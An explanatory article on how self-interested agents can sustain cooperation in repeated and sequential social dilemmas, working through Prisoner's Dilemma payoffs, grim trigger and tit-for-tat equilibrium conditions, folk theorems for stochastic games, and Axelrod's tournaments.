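# Self-Interested Reciprocity: How Selfish Agents Can Sustain Cooperation in Repeated and Sequential Social Dilemmas

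## What a social dilemma is and what self-interested reciprocity claims

In a social dilemma, each participant can gain by acting selfishly, although all of them would do better if everyone cooperated. For instance, two neighbouring petrol stations would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Self-interested reciprocity is one proposed solution. An agent that cares only about its own payoff may still cooperate if it expects its partner to reward cooperation and punish cheating later.

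The idea comes from game theory, and biologists have used it to explain how cooperation could evolve. Computer scientists now study it in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two arrested accomplices who can each stay silent or testify against the other. In the general game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are conventionally labelled T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a paper on a method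 for learning reciprocal behaviour, treats as canonical. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. A player therefore does better by defecting whatever the partner does (game theorists say that defection dominates). If both players reason this way, each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

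*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T − R, 2 points here). Fear is the loss avoided by defecting against a defector (P − S, 1 point here). The paper counts a game as a social dilemma if at least one of these motives is present and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). The last condition holds here because players who take turns average 2.5 points a round.

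That definition also admits Stag Hunt, where with their payoffs mutual cooperation yields 4 and defecting on a cooperator yields only 3, so fear is the only motive to defect. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a narrower definition that excludes Stag Hunt: in a social dilemma, a partner can always gain by exploiting someone who is committed to cooperating. The narrower definition suits a discussion of reciprocity better because a selfish Stag Hunt player who trusts the partner already has a reason to cooperate, without any threat of punishment.

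### Repeated games, strategies and equilibria

In a single round, no player can respond to a defection. In a repeated game, the same players play a one-round game (the stage game) over and over, and each can base their current move on what happened in earlier rounds.

The discount factor δ is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to this one's, so it determines how much later rounds matter. With δ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and endless mutual defection is worth 10. δ can also stand for the chance that there is a next round, in which case δ = 0.9 describes a match that lasts ten rounds on average.

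A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every possible history of play. Even in a two-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has 32 strategies (leaving out random choices), because a player must fix an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible first-round outcomes, and 2⁵ = 32. Many of these strategies ignore what the partner does. Reciprocity, or conditional cooperation, means using a strategy that cooperates or defects depending on how the partner has behaved. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

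A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most possible against a particular strategy of the partner's. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Two players who always cooperate, whatever happens, are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to constant defection and earn 5 a round instead of 3. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every value of δ, because cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless only loses a point each time. Repetition therefore never removes this bad outcome and can at most add better ones.

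### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

Outside textbook games, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single choice. A driver who lets others merge does so through many small actions, and the cooperation is visible only when those actions are taken together. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to model this.

*Self-Interested Reciprocity* starts from the Markov game, which has a state, such as the positions of everything on a board. At each step every player acts, and their combined actions, perhaps with some chance, determine the players' rewards and the next state. A policy gives the probability that a player takes each action, given what the player observes. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case in which the state never changes.

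To decide whether a Markov game is a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues take a set of policies classed as cooperative and a set classed as defecting, and pair them in all four combinations. The long-run returns are R, S, T and P. If these satisfy the inequalities above from some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Sorting the policies takes judgement. In their game Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, and the researchers sorted policies by how often they used the beam. A policy that fires it occasionally may belong to neither set.

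In Coins, a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich use, two players move on a 5 × 5 board, and each has a colour. Coins of either colour appear one at a time at random places. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the other player's coin therefore gives the taker 1 point but lowers the pair's total by 1. The pair does best if each player collects only its own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin.

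Suppose 100 coins appear, 50 of each colour, and that when both players want a coin, each gets it half the time. Two restrained players score 50 each. Two grabbers each pick up 50 coins but lose 2 points for each of the 25 coins of their own colour that the other takes, so both score 0. A grabber facing a restrained player scores 50 + 25 = 75, and the restrained player scores 25 − 50 = −25. These payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich's trained agents had the following average scores over 1,000 games for each pairing (the row player's score only).

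| | Partner takes only its own colour | Partner takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only its own colour | 68 (R) | −56 (S) |
| Takes everything | 109 (T) | 2 (P) |

The gap between the exploiter and the exploited agent is wider than a calculation based on turn-taking predicts. This would be consistent with a grabbing agent winning most of the races for contested coins.

Reducing a long game to a table of four payoffs leaves out how hard each behaviour is to learn, which partly determines what agents do. Gathering and Wolfpack, a pack-hunting game also from Leibo and colleagues, can both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that the harder skill to learn is aiming the beam at a rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

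In Coins, the board does not show who took which coin, so a policy that reacts only to the current board cannot treat a partner who has taken its coins differently from one who has left them alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a policy needs some form of memory to reward cooperation today with cooperation tomorrow.

### Selfish objectives and joint welfare

Let V₁ and V₂ be the long-run returns of two agents. A self-interested agent chooses its policy to maximize only its own return. The question is when two such agents will act in a way that maximizes V₁ + V₂ without an outside authority to enforce a deal.

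One could avoid the question by changing what the agents want. If both Prisoner's Dilemma players care about the total, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does, so the dilemma disappears. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) is a recent example of this approach. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) changes the agents' goals only in part. Its agents exchange information about their rewards, and each then learns from a reward that the exchange has adjusted, so that exploiting a neighbour is no longer worthwhile.

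An agent that maximises the total payoff can be exploited. With the same payoffs as before, if its partner always defects, the total is 5 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects. It therefore cooperates in every round, getting 0 while the partner gets 5. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly this outcome. In that study, an agent that adds an estimate of its partner's return to its own played against a selfish learner trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. The first agent averaged 0.7 and the selfish one 3.7, where complete exploitation would give 0 and 4.

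The severity of exploitation varies by game. In CleanUp-Lite, where somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow, the same kind of unconditional cooperator and a PPO partner reached a joint score of 18, against 14 for two PPO agents. The spread across five runs was about 5 points in both cases, so the improvement is suggestive at best. Still, the two agents' main difficulty in this game was dividing the work, and a generous partner helped with that.

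Defining "joint welfare" also involves a choice about how to divide rewards. In CleanUp-Lite, an algorithm trained directly on the total reward achieved a high total but left the two agents with very unequal shares. Lerer and Peysakhovich consider the sum a natural target in symmetric games like Coins but expect other situations to call for a different one.

If their objectives are left selfish, agents may never reach the cooperative outcome. In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, two PPO agents playing each other ended in mutual defection, with a joint reward of 2 out of a possible 6.

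Which drawback matters more depends on how many of the agents one controls. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. It distinguishes the perspective of a social planner, who is concerned with a whole population, from that of an individual trying to do well among others. A planner who trains every agent can give them all a shared objective, but an owner who sends one agent out among strangers cannot set the strangers' objectives. The paper also takes the agents' basic preferences as given, because it focuses mainly on cases where several parties' interests all count. For example, two companies' negotiating agents are supposed to serve different companies. Reciprocity is attractive in that setting because it is meant to achieve the joint gain even if neither agent values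 it.

An agent can behave conditionally without being selfish, though. Morri and colleagues also built a version of their agent that still cares about its partner's return but switches to a hostile policy for a fixed number of steps once the partner's behaviour has harmed it too much. Paired with that agent, the selfish PPO learner cooperated, and the joint reward rose to 5.99. This is good evidence that reciprocity can make a selfish partner cooperate, but it is little evidence that two selfish agents would cooperate with each other.

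### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that reciprocity "works" for selfish agents may mean that cooperation can be an equilibrium, that a particular reciprocal strategy is a good one to adopt, or that selfish learners will learn to cooperate. People often confuse these claims, and support for one can be quite weak support for another.

The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium when players are sufficiently patient. But an equilibrium only means that players who have already reached it cannot gain by changing strategy alone. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other.

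A designer must judge whether a strategy is a good one to commit to, because the agent's behaviour is fixed before an unknown partner responds to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich take the designer's view, following the political scientist Robert Axelrod. They want an agent that avoids exploitation, does well with other conditional cooperators, recovers from accidents and gives its partner a reason to cooperate. Its strategy need not be a best response to every partner. Tit-for-tat gives up one point in its first round against a constant defector, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the other partners will reciprocate.

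To illustrate the difference, they say that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, since the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. This is slightly too strong. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and tit-for-tat itself both earn 3 every round, so for patient players the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It fails a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires that threats be worth carrying out after any history of play. If one player defects once, two strict tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 a round. A patient victim would do better to ignore the defection and return to earning 3.

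Evidence from the simplest learners so far goes against the claim that training will lead selfish agents to reciprocity. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) had randomly initialised agents each improve their own return in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents learned to defect with high probability. The agents used exact gradients (the precise direction in which a small change of policy would raise the return), so noisy estimates cannot explain the result. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a similar result with agents that remembered the previous round and could therefore have learned tit-for-tat. They suggest that learners reach constant defection from a wider range of starting points than conditional cooperation.

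Foerster and colleagues then changed the learning rule so that each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will alter its partner's next update, an approach called opponent shaping. Pairs of these agents did learn to play tit-for-tat, though their objectives were as selfish as before.

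## How the prospect of future rounds can make cooperation pay

A selfish player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has to weigh the gain from defecting now against the later loss. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 extra points in that round. The later loss depends on how the partner reacts and on the discount factor δ.

### Grim trigger

The harshest reaction is grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting forever. Against a grim partner, a player who always cooperates gets 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats in the first round gets 5, and afterwards can do no better than 1 a round, so cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

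3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If δ is the chance that there is a next round, a match with δ = 1/2 lasts two rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating 5.67. Waiting to cheat later doesn't change the comparison, because players face the same prospects in round ten as in round one.

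Two grim players are therefore in Nash equilibrium whenever δ ≥ 1/2. Their threat is also credible, since a player who expects permanent defection can only lose by cooperating. However, if a player who reacts only to its partner's defections defects by accident, it will cooperate in the next round while its partner punishes it, getting 0 instead of 1. If a defection by either player starts the punishment, both defect from then on, and the pair is subgame-perfect.

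Punishment need not last forever. Suppose that after any defection both players defect for n rounds and then return to cooperating, and that any departure from the punishment restarts it. A cheater gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each of the n punishment rounds, so cheating doesn't pay if

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment is never enough, because δ is below 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.618, and three if it is at least 0.544. Shorter punishments do less damage after a mistake, but they work only if the players are more patient.

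### When two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on its partner's last move, so a player facing it is always in one of two situations, with tit-for-tat about to cooperate or about to defect. The best move in each situation is the same every time it comes up, which leaves three patterns of play to compare. The player can always cooperate, always defect, or alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next.

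Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 5 and then 1 a round, as it does against grim trigger, so it does no better than cooperating if δ ≥ 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − δ²). Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ). Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), cooperating is at least as good as alternating when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. For general payoffs, this condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

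| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

At δ = 0.6, tit-for-tat does not sustain cooperation from a selfish partner. Constant defection would earn the partner less than steady cooperation, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns it more. Tit-for-tat requires more patience than grim trigger because a cheater can restore cooperation by letting itself be exploited once, and then cheat again. Deterring alternation takes more patience than deterring constant defection whenever T + S is greater than R + P (5 against 4 here).

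Lerer and Peysakhovich's claim that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium is thus wrong if δ ≥ 2/3. Below 2/3 the claim holds, but not for the reason they give, because always cooperating isn't the best response there. The best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating if δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always defect if δ is below 1/4.

Subgame perfection also requires that retaliating be in a player's interest when the strategy calls for it. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and Ann defects once by mistake while Bob cooperates. If Bob retaliates, his payoffs from the next round on are 5, 0, 5, 0…, worth 5/(1 − δ²). If he keeps cooperating, Ann copies him and he gets 3/(1 − δ), which is better when δ exceeds 2/3. The same comparison determines whether cheating on tit-for-tat is worthwhile, so players patient enough not to cheat are also, except at exactly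 2/3, too patient to want to retaliate.

The other problem arises after both players have defected. Two tit-for-tat players would then defect forever, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) to each. If Ann instead cooperates once and then goes back to copying, her payoffs are 0, 5, 0, 5…, worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). This is higher if δ exceeds 1/4. So with these payoffs no value of δ makes a pair of tit-for-tat strategies subgame-perfect.

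Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper distinguishes an ordinary best response from a "perfect" one, which must remain best from any state of the game. Their claim holds in this stricter sense, since at δ ≥ 2/3 always cooperating is a perfect best response to tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat is not a perfect best response to itself. This limitation of tit-for-tat matters less when a designer fixes an agent's rule in advance, because the agent will retaliate whether or not retaliating is worthwhile at that moment. A player who can reconsider in each round is not committed to retaliating.

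### The folk theorem

The folk theorem extends the grim-trigger argument from mutual cooperation to almost any pattern of play. It got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

The folk theorem applies to payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them on average through some pattern of play, such as the 2.5 each that they get by taking turns exploiting each other. They are individually rational if no player gets less than its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax payoff is 1, because the worst a partner can do is defect, and a player can always get 1 by defecting too.

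Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from the classical folk theorem. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs if the players are patient enough. In the proof, the players agree on a pattern of play that yields the payoffs, and anyone who deviates is held to its minmax payoff forever after. If the discount factor δ is close enough to 1, the future losses from this punishment outweigh any one-off gain from deviating.

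The weakness of this version is that carrying out the punishment may hurt the punishers. James Friedman's 1971 version avoids the problem with a milder threat: if anyone strays from the pattern, play returns permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game. This threat is credible because no player can gain by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. However, the theorem then covers only payoffs that are better for everyone than the one-round equilibrium. This restriction doesn't narrow the theorem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection already gives each player its minmax payoff of 1, but it does in other games. Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Friedman's threat cannot sustain the outcome in which one firm leads and the other follows, because the follower earns less there than in the one-round equilibrium and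 would prefer to return to it.

Covering such cases requires making harsher threats credible. Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein had done this for players who do not discount the future, by also punishing anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can fail when players do discount the future. In their example, the punisher loses 2 points in each round of punishment, while the punished player gets 0. A reluctant punisher must therefore be threatened with a longer punishment than the one it is supposed to impose. The player who would impose that one must be threatened with a longer one still. Each step requires a δ closer to 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

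In their solution for two players, the players hold each other to the minmax payoff for a limited number of rounds and then return to the agreed pattern. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again, so each player endures it because that is the quickest way out. The limited punishments in the Prisoner's Dilemma above work the same way.

With three or more players, this can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each choose between two options. They all get 1 if they all choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average. Because everyone's payoffs are identical, the group cannot reward players for carrying out a punishment without also rewarding the player being punished.

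Their theorem for larger groups therefore adds a condition, full dimensionality, which roughly means that the players' payoffs can vary independently. This lets the group, after punishing a deviator, switch permanently to a pattern of play that gives the punishers slightly more than they would otherwise get. Their later paper, *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990), gives conditions under which requiring threats to be credible rules out no equilibrium payoffs once δ passes a calculable cutoff.

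### Games whose state changes

These theorems assume that players repeat the same one-round game. In the Markov games that model sequential social dilemmas, which economists call stochastic games, an action also changes the situation the players face next, so a player who cheats may gain more than one round's payoff. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that the folk theorem extends to a wide range of these games if players are very patient.

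The main restriction rules out games in which one player can change the state irreversibly. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, explain that Dutta's theorem covers irreducible games, in which no single player can prevent the game from eventually getting from any state to any other. In these games, as δ approaches 1, the payoffs that players can reach and the payoffs to which others can hold them no longer depend on the current state, so the others can still punish a player who cheats, whatever that player has done to the state.

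The result can fail if one player can change the state permanently. Suppose a player who defected on a cooperator also seized an asset that gave it 4 a round forever, whatever anyone did afterwards. It would get 5 and then 4 a round, which is better than 3 a round from mutual cooperation at every value of δ. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give a more extreme case, in which any one-shot game can be the opening round of a stochastic game that then moves permanently to a second state. If players can't be rewarded or punished in the second state, patience doesn't help sustain cooperation in the opening round.

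Taken literally, irreducibility is a very strict condition. In Coins, a player can stay in one corner and so keep the game from reaching any state where that player stands elsewhere. This is probably harmless, because new coins keep appearing and the players' starting positions should hardly affect their long-run scores. The danger is clearer in a fishery that one boat can empty.

A δ close to 1 may mean that players care about the distant future, as in Dutta's theorem, or only that they move very often. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study games in which the time between moves shrinks while the players' impatience and the rate of state changes per unit of time stay the same. The state then rarely changes between moves, and it may have changed little by the time later payoffs are too heavily discounted to matter to the players.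 Pęski and Wiseman had to redefine the feasible and individually rational payoffs to prove a folk theorem for these games. An agent that acts many times a second has a δ near 1 from one action to the next, but this alone doesn't put it in the situation that Dutta analysed.

### Computing an equilibrium

Computer scientists have turned the proof of the folk theorem into a procedure for finding equilibria. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) does this for two-player games that can be written as a payoff table. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the game. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012; first presented in 2008) extends the method to repeated Markov games, for which a full table would be infinitely large.

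Their algorithm first computes the threats. For each player, it solves a version of the game in which the other player tries only to minimize that player's payoff. This yields the payoff each player can guarantee itself and an attack strategy for each to use against the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1, and the attack is to defect.

The algorithm then looks for the fairest efficient outcome, the one that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their guaranteed payoffs. It treats the players as a single decision-maker that maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, and adjusts the weights. Putting all the weight on one player leads to (5, 0) or (0, 5). Equal weights lead to (3, 3), where each player gets 2 points more than its guarantee, and the search stops. In harder games each step at least halves the area left to search, so a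 few steps are enough. Finally, the algorithm uses the attack strategies as threats to enforce the chosen behaviour. If the game offers no mutual gain, each player just plays defensively.

The guarantee applies to infinitely patient players, who care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Each round is also a complete Markov game that starts from the same initial state. A player who cheats can do lasting damage within a round, but the next round resets the game and gives the partner a new chance to punish. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent that will play a long game only once has no next round in which to punish.

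Larger groups are harder for computational reasons too. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) showed that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with three players is intractable under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) replied that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the players have limited computing power and can keep track of past play, and if public-key encryption is possible. The two papers differ in how they model the players, which matters for artificial agents because their computing power is limited.

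### Many equilibria

The egalitarian outcome is one of infinitely many that patient players can sustain in equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can sustain constant mutual defection or any feasible pair of payoffs above 1 each, including pairs in which one player gets nearly 4.33 and the other barely more than 1.

Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round, while Bob cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Ann averages 1.5 points a round and Bob 4. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. At δ = 0.9, following the pattern gives Ann a discounted total of 15.8, compared with 14 if she defects in the first round. In an even round, when Bob defects, she gets 14.2 from that point on by cooperating and 10 by defecting. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, even though Ann gets only about half of the 30 she would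 get from mutual cooperation.

For some payoffs, equilibria other than mutual defection exist even when players are too impatient for full cooperation. With the conventional payoffs, Ann and Bob can take turns exploiting each other, under threat of permanent defection, whenever δ ≥ 1/4. The player whose turn it is to lose gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and so on in alternation. The discounted total is 5δ/(1 − δ²), which is then at least as much as the 1/(1 − δ) from defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, however, constant defection is the only equilibrium below δ = 1/2.

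The folk theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, so predicting what players will do also requires a theory of how they choose among equilibria. For agents that learn, the choice depends on the learning process.

### Risk dominance

One such theory uses risk dominance, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. A strategy is risk dominant if it is the better choice for a player who does not know which of two equilibria the partner has in mind and so gives each a probability of one half.

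Suppose the only options are to defect always or to reciprocate, by either grim trigger or tit-for-tat. (The two earn the same against these opponents.) Two reciprocators get 3/(1 − δ) each. A reciprocator facing a defector gets 0 and then 1 a round, worth δ/(1 − δ), while the defector gets 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Two defectors get 1/(1 − δ) each. With even odds, reciprocating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ).

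The δ/(1 − δ) terms cancel, and multiplying by 1 − δ leaves 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 1, so δ ≥ 3/5. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

Unlike the grim-trigger threshold, this one depends on S, the payoff from being exploited, because a player who is unsure of its partner might receive S, while two players who are already cooperating never do. At δ = 0.55, mutual reciprocity is an equilibrium, yet a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to reciprocate or defect earns 3.94 on average by reciprocating and 4.22 by defecting.

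With the same payoffs, reciprocating is worthwhile if a player believes its partner will reciprocate with probability at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Lowest probability of a reciprocating partner that makes reciprocating worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At δ = 1/2, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, even a slight doubt that the partner will reciprocate makes defection better. At δ = 0.9, reciprocating is worth the risk even if the partner will almost certainly defect, because it gains 16 points if the partner reciprocates and loses only one if the partner defects.

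Risk dominance is a plausible account of caution, and experimenters have compared thresholds like this one with how people play. But it assumes that players expect even odds and choose between only two strategies, and the theory justifies neither assumption. Players may have good reason to expect other odds, and they have many more strategies. The limit to two strategies matters for tit-for-tat. When δ is between 3/5 and 2/3, tit-for-tat passes the risk-dominance test against constant defection, but a partner who thinks of alternating between defection and cooperation can still exploit it.

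## Tit-for-tat and the Axelrod tournaments

The folk theorem doesn't specify which strategy a player should use against a partner whose plans are unknown. In 1979, Robert Axelrod began to study that question by experiment. He invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had the programs play each other. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament with more entries.

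### The first tournament

Axelrod recruited 14 entries, mainly from game theorists in psychology, political science, economics, sociology and mathematics. He added a program called RANDOM, which cooperates half the time whatever its partner does. Each of the 15 programs played one match against every other program and one against a copy of itself. A match lasted 200 rounds, and the entrants knew this in advance. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200. The program with the highest average over its 15 matches won.

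The game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry. It came first with an average score of 504, and a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.

Eight of the programs were "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are not the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds. They took the top eight places, with average scores from 472 to 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. The nice programs did well mainly because they got about 600 points from each match with one another. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) concluded that even a pragmatic individualist has reason to cooperate as long as the other side does, and to be somewhat forgiving.

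### Coming first without beating anyone

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match. If the partner defects while tit-for-tat cooperates, the partner gets 5 points and tit-for-tat gets 0. Tit-for-tat then defects until the partner cooperates again. In that round, tit-for-tat gets 5 and the partner gets 0, which levels the score. The scores can become unequal again only if the partner defects first. Tit-for-tat therefore finishes every match either level or 5 points behind. In the first tournament, it lost to Scott Feld's program by 280 to 285 and to Johann Joss's by 225 to 230.

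A program can still come first this way because the ranking depends on total points. Suppose half of a program's partners play tit-for-tat and the other half always defect. Over 200 rounds, tit-for-tat gets 600 points from the first kind of partner and 199 from the second, an average of 399.5. A program that always defects never loses a match, but it gets only 204 and 200, an average of 202.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, object that most sports rank competitors by wins. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) When they re-ranked the first tournament by wins, tit-for-tat came last with none, and Feld's program, eleventh on points, came first with 12. The rankings by wins and by points were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45,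 so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

This objection matters little for self-interested reciprocity, because total points are the right measure for a self-interested agent.

### How much the first result depended on the other entries

A more serious problem is that tit-for-tat's lead depended on who else entered. Axelrod called two programs, one by Jim Graaskamp and one by Leslie Downing, "kingmakers". Neither was nice or did well, but the nice programs' scores against them varied so much that these two largely determined the order of the top eight.

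| Program | Average over all matches | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 597 | 597 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 |
| Friedman | 473 | 307 | 207 |
| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 |

Tit-for-tat averaged 4 points more than Tideman and Chieruzzi's program overall, but it scored 287 points more than their program did against Graaskamp's. Without those matches, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have averaged 514 and tit-for-tat 498.

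Tit-for-tat did worse than its rivals against partners that do not respond to its moves. It scored 441 points against RANDOM, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 573. Friedman's program, which was grim trigger according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, scored 598. Constant defection earns an average of 3 points a round against RANDOM, or 600 in a match. Tit-for-tat earns less because it returns RANDOM's cooperation, which does not make RANDOM cooperate more.

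Rapoport and colleagues also used the original match scores to test a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the winner of each group went on to a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42.1% of them, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8%.

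These percentages make the difference between the programs look larger than it was. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Stein and Rapoport's each scored 600 against tit-for-tat's 595, which is the result when a program cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two. When all three finalists are nice, such a program can win by very little. In one of the paper's examples, tit-for-tat lost the final to Stein and Rapoport's program by one point, with each scoring about 1,800. The new format therefore rewarded programs for exploiting a known final round, so its results are weak evidence of how to play when the end is uncertain.

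Rapoport and colleagues' last objection is that Axelrod used only one set of payoffs. In earlier experiments with seven versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah found that people cooperated between 26.8% and 77.4% of the time, depending on the payoffs. Cooperation was lowest when T, R, P and S were 50, 1, −1 and −50. Those payoffs raise the minimum discount factor at which tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation from 2/3, under Axelrod's payoffs, to 0.96. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat would lose a tournament with still more extreme payoffs of 200 and −200, since being exploited once would wipe out the gains from a long period of cooperation. They did not test this, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

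### The second tournament

Axelrod then published his analysis and invited new entries. This time he got 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and he added RANDOM again to make 63. Axelrod (1980) emphasises in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the entrants could design their programs around the lessons of the first round. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

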